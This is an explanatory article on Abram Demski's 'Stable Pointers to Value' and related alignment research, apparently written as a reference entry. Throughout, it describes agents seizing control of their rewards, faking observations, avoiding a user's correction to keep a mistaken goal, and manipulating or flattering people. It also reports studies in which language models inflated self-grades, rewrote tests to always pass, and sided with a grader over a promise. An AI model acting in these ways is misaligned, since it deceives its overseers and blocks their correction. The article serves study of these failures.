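# Abram Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function"

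## What the post asks

"Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function" asks how designers could make an AI refer to human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full, without giving the AI a reason to change the thing it refers to. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, published the short post on 17 August 2017. It appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site for mathematical work on AI agents, and is also on the forum LessWrong. Most of the post writes up a conversation with Demski's colleague Scott Garrabrant.

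Demski published two sequels in 2018. *Stable Pointers to Value II* is about how to give an agent goals about the world rather than its own sensor readings, and the third post is about a cautious way of searching for good plans. He later placed all three in a sequence called *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019) and labelled its contents "brainstorming" posts. The label fits the 2017 post, in which he wanted to show that several problems people were working on separately have a common structure. He doesn't prove a theorem or rank the proposals.

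### Utility, reward and wireheading

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose someone going for a walk assigns 10 to staying dry with both hands free, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

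A reward is a number that an agent receives from outside after it acts, as a pupil receives a mark after an exam. A reward maximizer predicts the rewards it will receive and picks the actions that make their total as large as possible. The term describes a design. Engineers train many systems with rewards, but those systems don't necessarily plan this way. A utility function scores what happens, and receiving a reward is one of the things that can happen. The difference between reward and utility is easy to miss because the two ordinarily go together, as when a pupil learns the material and gets the marks.

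The standard idealised reward maximizer is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own world, give its rule for choosing the action at step $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

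The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be generating the agent's observations and rewards, $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, and $U$ is the machine that runs it (here $U$ does not stand for utility). AIXI considers every program that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with the observations $o$ and rewards $r$, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step, $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average that total over the environment's possible responses, on the assumption that the agent will choose its best action at each later step.

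AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine could carry this out, though every environment it considers is computable. The bracket matters for Demski's question because it contains only rewards, and how a reward came about doesn't affect the sum.

Demski and Garrabrant suppose that AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. The programmers hope AIXI will work out what they like and do more of it. But AIXI can get more reward by taking control of the button, so it does that instead. This is wireheading, which means raising a measure of success by interfering with the measure or its source, instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. A pupil who alters the teacher's mark book does the same thing.

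One reason to want the button is that the programmers can't write out what they like. A value learner is an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and treats some of its experience as evidence about which one is. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group note on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares such an agent to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The helper's aim is indirect, but the helper can act on a best guess while finding out more. Most of the difficulty in Demski's post comes from the aim being indirect.

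### Pointers, and using a function versus mentioning it

The "pointer" in the title is a programming term for a piece of data that holds the address of a place in the computer's memory. To dereference a pointer is to go to that address and read what is there. Similarly, a page number in an index gives the location of a passage, however long, without reproducing any of it.

Something similar would be very convenient for human values. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) describes a "compressed pointer", a small amount of information that directs a system at human values. The system could then aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them, and fill in the details as it learned.

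The drawback of this convenience is that anyone who writes something new at an address changes what the pointer delivers, even though the pointer itself stays the same. A programmer can manage this, but it is more worrying when a capable agent follows the pointer, can write to the address, and scores its own success by what it finds there.

Demski describes the problem using philosophy's distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is on the Seine" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, putting quotation marks around a word creates an expression that refers to that word.

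Demski compares two kinds of agent with a utility module, the component that calculates how good things are. A reward maximizer tries to maximize whatever the module ends up computing, so it can succeed by changing the module to give higher values. An observation-utility agent, a design due to Daniel Dewey, scores predicted futures with the function it has now, even if that function later changes. Demski describes the reward maximizer as maximizing "the function in the utility module", and drops the quotation marks for the observation-utility agent because its goal is the particular function now in the module.

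To illustrate the difference, suppose two house-sitters are each left a letter asking them to feed the cat and water the tomatoes. One wants whatever the letter asks for to get done. He can do the chores, or he can replace the letter with one that asks him to lie on the sofa. Both fully satisfy his aim, and replacing the letter is less work. The other house-sitter adopts the letter's contents as her own aims, so she wants the cat fed and the tomatoes watered. She is just as able to forge a letter, but nobody has to forbid it or lock the letter away, because she judges the forgery by what would happen to the cat and the tomatoes and sees nothing to gain from it.

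She could do this only because the letter was short and she had read it. Bostrom describes a harder case, in which the values are written on a sheet of paper inside a sealed envelope and the agent's goal is to realise whatever the sheet describes. The agent can't adopt the values because it doesn't know them, so it has to work through a description ("the values in the envelope").

Human values pose the same problem in a harder form, because the envelope is a population of living people whose minds change in response to what happens around them. Demski writes that we have some idea how to maximize "human values" but don't know how to maximize human values, and compares the task to dereferencing a pointer. A stable pointer would be a reference to someone's values that gives the agent no reason to change those values or the evidence for them. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar definition,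 in which the reference is indirect because the values are not available to optimize directly, and it must not encourage the agent to hack the place where the values are kept.

It is unclear how much the use/mention distinction helps. It describes the house-sitters very well. For the sealed envelope, it identifies the problem but offers no remedy, and Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that the analysis "doesn't obviously point toward a way to address the problem."

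### An agent inside its world

All of this assumes that the agent can reach the place where its values are stored. *Embedded Agency* uses two characters to explain why this should normally be the case. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy is in the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her decisions are part of that world.

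Demski and Garrabrant give four features of an embedded agent like Emmy. It has no well-defined input and output channels; it is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it; it can reason about itself and improve itself; and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They warn against treating these features as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs end. Such copies are essential to Demski's 2017 example.

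An agent can wirehead without being fully embedded in its world. AIXI, like Alexei, is what Demski and Garrabrant call a "dualistic" agent, one whose calculations take place outside the world it acts on. But its rewards come from inside that world, which is enough to make the button a target. Embedding the agent adds two more targets. Its utility module is now hardware or code that it could alter like any other object. It can also persuade or mislead the people whose values it is supposed to serve, or change their circumstances. Whether it has a reason to do any of this depends on how its goal refers to the module or the people, so Demski concentrates on that reference rather than on security measures.

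The survey places stable pointers under "robust delegation", the problem of an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is so much more intelligent. The human programmer is the weaker party here. The successor's task also looks odd, since it must learn and respect the goals of something comparatively slow and easy to manipulate.

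The title of the 2017 post uses "embedded" in an unusual sense. The agent is part of what its utility function refers to, so its behaviour helps determine what counts as good.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses nearly the same name for a different problem. He took the name from Demski's posts, and in *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) he thought that he and Demski meant the same thing but was "not 100% sure".

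Wentworth starts by observing that people care about things they infer and never directly perceive. For example, we infer a stranger's happiness from a smile, which might be a grimace. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. These variables belong to a person's model of the world, and an AI with a better model may have nothing that matches them. Wentworth asks which variables in the world or in the AI's model, if any, correspond to those in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. A difficult case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. What should a helpful AI do for this person, given that ghosts don't exist?

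This is a problem of translation, while Demski's is a problem of incentives, and solving one would not solve the other. An AI that knew exactly what in the world each human concern refers to, and aimed to satisfy those concerns, might still do best by talking people into having fewer of them. The translation problem would also remain for an AI that could not influence anyone, because it would still have to decide what to do about the ghosts.

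Demski's 2021 post makes much the same distinction. It breaks the pointers problem into five parts, identifies Wentworth's main concern as "ontology mismatch" (the two parties divide up the world differently), and treats wireheading and human manipulation as a mostly independent part that would remain even if the mismatch were solved.

A bad translation can produce bad incentives. Demski's example is an AI that models depression as a bundle of linked conditions, with no single variable for it. If its designers tell it to eliminate depression, they don't want it to adopt the goal of convincing people that depression is gone. An AI that did so would have misunderstood what the word refers to, and the misunderstanding would give it a motive to deceive.

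### The steps of the argument

Demski starts with the easy problem of wireheading. A reward maximizer has a reason to tamper with the box that issues its rewards, but it loses that reason once its designers have it evaluate plans with the box instead of predicting what rewards the box will issue. In the hard problem, no such box is available because the values lie in people, whom the agent has to learn from and can also influence. Demski then turns to the embedded agent of the title, which has a definite utility function but cannot finish computing it. This agent faces the hard problem again when the unfinished computation turns out to contain a copy of the agent.

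## The easy problem: evaluating plans with the present utility function

In the easy problem, Demski generously assumes that the designers already have a utility function they are content with and can calculate it from what the agent observes. They put the calculation in a box and then only have to connect the box to the agent. To prevent wireheading, Demski would have the box score the agent's plans instead of issuing rewards.

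### Dewey's three decision rules

The remedy comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, a conference paper that gives three rules for choosing an action. Let $h$ stand for a complete history, meaning the record of everything the agent does and observes up to the last step, $m$. The part before step $k$ is $h_{<k}$, and $P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)$ is the probability that the whole record will turn out to be $h$, given the past and the agent's next action, $a_k$. In this notation, which is slightly simpler than Dewey's, a reward maximizer chooses

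$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The sum runs over every possible history, weighting the rewards from step $k$ onwards by the history's probability. The agent takes the action with the largest total. AIXI also maximizes expected reward, but here any predictor $P$ can replace its weighted list of programs.

An observation-utility agent replaces the rewards with a utility function $U$ of the whole history:

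$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} U(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Whatever happens to the box in the course of $h$, the agent scores $h$ with the $U$ it has when it chooses. A value learner doesn't know which $U$ is right, so it averages over the candidates:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k) \sum_{U} U(h)\, P(U \mid h)$$

Here $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in the history.

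Suppose an agent keeps a firm's accounts, and the box scores each day's work. An honest day scores 10. The agent could instead leave the accounts undone and spend the day rewiring the box to read 100. The box as currently wired would score that day 0. The reward maximizer tampers because it would then receive 100 instead of 10. The observation-utility agent scores both plans with the box as currently wired, so it does the accounts.

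Better locks would make tampering less attractive to the reward maximizer but wouldn't change the observation-utility agent's comparison. If tampering worked only one time in five and otherwise earned nothing, the reward maximizer would still expect 20 from it, and would return to the accounts only if the chance of success fell below one in ten. The observation-utility agent expects 0 from tampering at any chance of success. Demski makes a similar argument about patches such as punishing the agent for manipulating its rewards or making it believe that manipulation is impossible. Designers who rely on these patches will constantly struggle with an agent whose incentives are wrong, and changing the design makes the patches unnecessary.

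The value learner also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that the firm wants its accounts in euros and 20 per cent sure that it wants dollars, and that accounts are worth 10 in the right currency and 0 in the wrong one. Starting in euros without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If asking first lowers the value by 1 and settles the matter, asking is worth 9 whatever the answer. The agent can anticipate this because $P(U \mid h)$ depends on the complete history, including answers it hasn't heard yet. Tampering with the box still scores 0 under both candidates. But the designers have to supply $P(U \mid h)$, which amounts to specifying what counts as evidence about values. Dewey's claim that the agent can't then steer its own learning depends on how well they do this.

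### Agents that foresee a change of goal

The function in the box may be the wrong one. An agent that evaluates plans with its present function has no reason to inflate its score, but it may not let anyone correct the function.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

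$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each $\Theta$ (theta) is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but by mistake the rock value starts at +1 and the diamond value at −1. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip the values itself on two squares.

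A standard learner adds up the rewards it will observe, so it sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent at step $k$ scores all later states with the values in force at step $k$. This applies the observation-utility idea to a function that can change. It leaves open what a planning agent should assume about how it will act after its function has changed, and the agent needs some such assumption because the history $h$ in Dewey's rules includes its later actions.

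A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes the change into account. It foresees that after meeting the user it would collect diamonds, which its present function scores at −1 each, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal even if the function changed. It therefore expects that passing the user and having the values flipped would neither lower nor raise its score. Since it doesn't avoid the user, it receives the correction, then plans with the corrected function and gathers diamonds.

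With one rock and one diamond in play, these outcomes give the following scores:

| Agent | What becomes of its reward function | In the goal area | Score by its own final function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | It sets both values to +1 | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | It keeps the mistaken values | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | The user corrects it | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

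The TI-considering agent does worse by the designers' standard than the agent that tampers. It has no incentive to wirehead, but it protects the wrong goal.

Whether that faithfulness is desirable depends on what the designers fear. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found self-modification harmless when the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. The 2016 paper counted it as a danger that an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't account for its own modification, might be indifferent to changes in its goal. By 2021, much the same indifference had become useful because it let the user correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues don't rank the two designs, because a TI-considering agent protects a good utility function from accidents and a TI-ignoring agent lets people replace a bad one. The TI-ignoring agent can also contradict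 itself, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them.

These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues think are easy to miss. Both designs need the reward function to be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might adopt a friendlier goal to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also need the function to score only the state of the world, not the function's own settings. The TI-considering agent also needs a reward function that carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

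The analysis also assumes discrete time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent embedded in its world has no such channels, so the proofs don't carry over directly to the agents Demski has in mind.

### Faked observations

The accounts agent could also cheat by leaving the box alone and taping a picture of finished accounts over the camera that supplies the box with information. The function would be intact but would award 10 for a day on which nothing got done. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's input as a separate kind of tampering, and trace it to the "delusion box" that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. In the grid-world version, the agent sees only a few nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens. It earns the most by covering its view with these pictures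 and then going to the goal area.

Dewey's rules contain one answer, because $U$ takes the whole history as input, including the agent's actions. A history in which the agent tapes a picture to the camera differs from one in which it does the accounts, even if the camera shows the same thing at the end. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem. The proof somewhat sidesteps the difficulty, since the function rewards only that way of acting. In their example, it rewards the agent for going up one square, moving right and then stopping, and anyone able to write that function could have programmed the movements directly.

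In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its own camera still knows that the accounts are unfinished, so its reward stays low. Everitt and colleagues show that this works if the reward function can correctly identify from those beliefs whether the task is complete, and if the agent's observations sometimes reveal its progress.

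The problem of changing goals returns when a reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the accounts are done as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads only the first number would then give the opposite result, although nothing in the office had changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore also want to preserve its predictive model, while a TI-ignoring agent will leave it alone.

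A reader of Demski's post asked whether the delusion box belonged to the easy problem or the hard one, and suspected it was neither. Demski answered that it has both forms. In the easy form, the agent's world model correctly represents the delusion box as fake, so evaluating plans with that model removes the temptation. The hard form arises because nobody can build a perfect model of the world, so the model may also fail to represent some "generalized delusion boxes" as fake. The conditions on Hibbard's proposal support this answer. They require the agent's beliefs to track the task, and a delusion that the model represented as real would violate that requirement.

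### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The agents discussed so far plan by an explicit rule, but engineers don't usually build language models that way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may or may not plan to obtain reward.

Dewey took this more or less for granted, writing that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disagrees. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that training does not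 generally produce agents like this, because a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those might be about pizza rather than about reward.

Years after Demski's post appeared, Turner objected in the comments that the easy and hard problems both depend on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. He argued that designers should work out which rewards would instil good values in the agent instead of treating human judgement as a black box.

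Demski conceded part of this. He agreed that agents don't seize control of their rewards "by definition", and called that a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. He worries instead that no feedback can count against a model that makes the wireheading mistake, because all feedback comes from the process that hands out the rewards. A model that accurately predicts that process, including any tampering with it, will always predict the rewards at least as well as a model that has learned the intended task.

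Turner replied that the order of training matters. Suppose an agent comes to care about making diamonds before it knows that it is in training. When it later learns about rewards, it already earns them by making diamonds, so there may be almost no further updates that make it care about reward itself. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He understood deep networks to contain all the candidate hypotheses more or less from the start, so that the order of the evidence makes little difference, though he thought this was truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thought this argument implied too much, since an agent that cared about diamonds could set its own learning rate to zero and keep caring about them. He also denied that reinforcement learning selects for predicting rewards at all.

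Demski seems right that feedback can't rule out a reward-seeking model, but his argument doesn't establish how often training will produce one. Turner's point about order works best for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about reward. He acknowledges this in a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he gives up the argument that reward-seeking can't take hold because systems don't know about reward early in training. Language models have already been trained on text about rewards, and about AIs that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins.

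### Models that set their own scores

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model directly controlled its reward, which was the grade from 0 to 1 that it gave its own answer. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy determined its reward. In the control condition, the model did no grading and the outside measure again determined its reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

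On summaries, the Selfgrade version of Llama soon had an average reward of about 0.95 and an accuracy of about 0.05, while the control reached about 0.20 on both. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92. Some of this was overconfidence, because the Honest models also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55. The remaining 0.37 or so came from letting the grade set the reward. On film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, Selfgrade models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic but still inflated its grades.

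This supports Demski's claim about feedback, because nothing in the Selfgrade condition could penalise a high grade, and training raised the grades. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals. Training that rewards high grades will produce a habit of writing them whether or not the model has any notion of reward, and the models never had to choose between finishing the task and being rewarded.

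Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a setup closer to the box in Demski's post. Two small models could rewrite the code that tested their solutions to programming problems, though nothing suggested that they do so. The models tried this from the first steps, but their own solutions failed the tests they wrote. They went back to honest attempts for a while, but the problems were too hard, and they then replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, one of the two, Phi-4-mini, earned enough reward honestly and never went back to tampering. This gives some support to Turner's view that the circumstances of training can keep tampering from taking hold, although the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, went back to tampering even on the easier problems.

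It is debatable whether editing a test counts as tampering with reward. In a later essay, Turner distinguishes optimizing the reward signal for its own sake from satisfying a specification in unintended ways, and argues that nearly all the behavior observed so far is of the second kind. One reader described an AI that was supposed to speed up a program and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this case similar to the delusion box.

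An experimenter has to separate the reward from the intended task to find out what a model is pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training models on documents that described what the grader rewards, then changing the description. In one test, a model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training.

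This experiment counts more heavily against Turner than the others do, because a model indifferent to reward should not adjust its behaviour to the grader's preferences. It doesn't refute his narrower current prediction. Turner expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that both reliably picks reward over the task, in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied settings, and interferes with the reward signal itself. The o3 version followed the grader's preferences but did not tamper with the grader.

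Demski's last argument in the exchange doesn't depend on whether that prediction is correct. Suppose trainers show an AI many examples of tampering with its own circuitry, penalise them all, and successfully train it not to tamper. The AI could still learn to manipulate the people who decide what to reward, because none of the examples covered that.

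## The hard problem: learning values from people the agent can influence

People are harder to protect from an AI than a box is, because an AI that learns from people can't avoid affecting them. Its questions and suggestions can change what they want or say they want. Demski's hard problem is to make an agent want to satisfy a human without giving it a reason to change the human to be easier to satisfy.

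Suppose an assistant plans a family's holidays and aims for whatever the family will be happy with. It could find them a good hotel by the sea, or it could persuade them that they would rather stay at home, which is cheap and rarely goes wrong. The observation-utility design doesn't prevent this persuasion, because the assistant's present utility function refers to whatever the family ends up wanting, and a wish to stay at home is very easy to satisfy.

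An obvious repair is to make the assistant serve what the family wants now. But the assistant has to learn what that is from what the family says and does later, and it can influence both.

### Dewey's footnote

Dewey thought that a value learner would not have this incentive. According to a footnote in *Learning What to Value*, an agent that obeys the axioms of probability cannot act to raise the probability of any utility function.

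The same reasoning applies to ordinary evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has an infection. She orders a test that will raise her estimate to 80 per cent one time in three and otherwise lower it to 5 per cent. The average of her possible later estimates is still 30 per cent. If she expected the test to raise her estimate, she ought to have raised it already. For a value learner, the corresponding equation is

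$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where a policy, $\pi$ (pi), is the agent's rule for choosing its actions.

The doctor's average stays the same whichever test she orders, because the test doesn't change whether the patient has the infection. The equation holds for the value learner if the right utility function is also a fact that its actions can't change. But the axioms of probability allow the right utility function to depend on what the agent does, just as they allow the chance of a wet floor to depend on whether someone spills water. If the designers' rule is that the right function is whichever one the family names in August, the assistant can make "stay at home" more probable by talking to the family in July, without breaking any axiom.

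*Value learners & wireheading*, an online commentary on Dewey's paper, suggests testing for this weakness by imagining that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains and working out whether pressing it would have positive expected utility for the AI. Even an AI that only picks out handwritten 9s can fail this test if human corrections determine its future utility function.

The doctor also has no stake in the test's result, at least as far as her estimate is concerned, but a value learner may have one. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process.

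### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines what can go wrong. Its reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense.

Let $\mu$ (mu) stand for an environment, meaning a full specification of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities $P(U \mid \mu)$, one set for each environment, such that

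$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(U \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent then learns about values only by learning which environment it is in. If no such probabilities exist, the process is influenceable.

Riggability concerns the average result of learning. A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U$$

which is the weighted mixture of utility functions that the agent should expect to end up with. It is unriggable if every policy gives the same mixture, at every stage of the history.

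An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change the prior probability of each environment, so the expected weight on $U$ is $\sum_\mu P(U \mid \mu)P(\mu)$ under any policy. Dewey's footnote makes the same argument but omits the condition that the process be uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

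| The child's prior belief | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

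If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and either parent can reveal it. If the child knows that they disagree, it asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. In effect, the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask. It would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under both utility functions, because 9 is more than 1. It would do so even though asking the mother would then be worse than asking the father under either utility function.

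In the middle row, the child can't make "banker" more likely, yet there is no fact for it to learn. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in every environment that fits her answer, including this one. By the same argument, the father's answer means medicine must be right in this environment. They can't both be right, so the required $P(U \mid \mu)$ doesn't exist.

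This matters because an agent can exploit an influenceable process without shifting the odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its own side to lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

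Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of environments. But the uninfluenceable process may need odd utility functions. For the middle row, when both parents say "banker", it uses one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's score. It seems unlikely that anyone would recognise this as what the parents meant.

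### Pointless questions and convenient ignorance

They also trained agents on a version of the example in a grid of twelve squares. Money worth 10 to a banker is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor is one square south. The father is one square west of the start, and the mother is two squares east. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two careers equal weight, and the mother's answer counts as the correct one.

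In one run, the mother would always say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent could learn this from experience. Going straight to the money would have earned the most, 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The agent instead walked to the mother and back before collecting it, and earned 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Its learning rule counted only answers it had actually received, so under that rule going straight to the money would have scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

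When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because an answer would have limited its score to less than 1. Without an answer, it could take the money and score 4.9 by its own measure. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

With all four combinations equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to score 5.2, but its true expected score was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walked to the mother.

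### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable goal, but one told to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own instructions. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximize what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

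To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy, $\pi_0$, and define the right values as what the process would have concluded under that policy:

$$P(U \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(U \mid h)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would have said. The agent no longer had to visit her if it knew her answer, and it gained nothing by avoiding her. It earned the 9.9 and the 0.9 that the other agent had failed to earn.

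Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance, perhaps even the definitions of "asking" and "parent".

The agent may also ignore later corrections. Suppose people watch it work and realise that the note they would have written was a mistake. The agent treats their protest only as evidence of what they would have written. If it already knows that, it could understand the protest and still carry on. The remedy therefore suits values that people can state well at the outset, but human values are difficult because nobody can state them that well.

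### Inferring values from behaviour

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game for the same payoff, and the robot learns from the person's behaviour what the payoff rewards. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski classes CIRL with observation-utility agents because the robot evaluates plans with a utility function it is uncertain about. He adds that someone still has to define how much the human likes a plan, and that this is usually open to manipulation.

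In theory, the learning is uninfluenceable because the person's values are a fact outside the robot's control. But this depends on the robot correctly modelling how behaviour reveals values. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a user wants plan A. It assumes that 80 per cent of users who want A will nod when it suggests A, and that 20 per cent of the others will. A nod therefore raises its estimate to 80 per cent, and a refusal lowers it to 20 per cent. The two responses are equally likely, so on average the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

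Now suppose the robot discovers that users always nod after a compliment, but its rule for interpreting nods ignores compliments. It can expect to raise its estimate from 50 to 80 per cent by giving one, and it has a reason to do so if plan A is easier to carry out. With a correct rule, a nod after a compliment would not change its estimate, so the robot would gain nothing by flattering users. Dewey's value learner can have the same fault if its rule for interpreting evidence doesn't match its predictions.

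People may also lack a settled preference for the robot to infer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. A preference between two unfamiliar texts is presumably less settled than a parent's wish for a child to be safe, but developers routinely use such comparisons to train language models.

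### Approval of single actions

Approval-directed agents, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, rely on human judgement more directly. The agent, Arthur, takes whichever action his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains that Hugh's ratings can be hypothetical. Arthur may make billions of small decisions each second, and the relevant rating is the one Hugh would give after thinking about a decision in depth, perhaps with many assistants and powerful computers.

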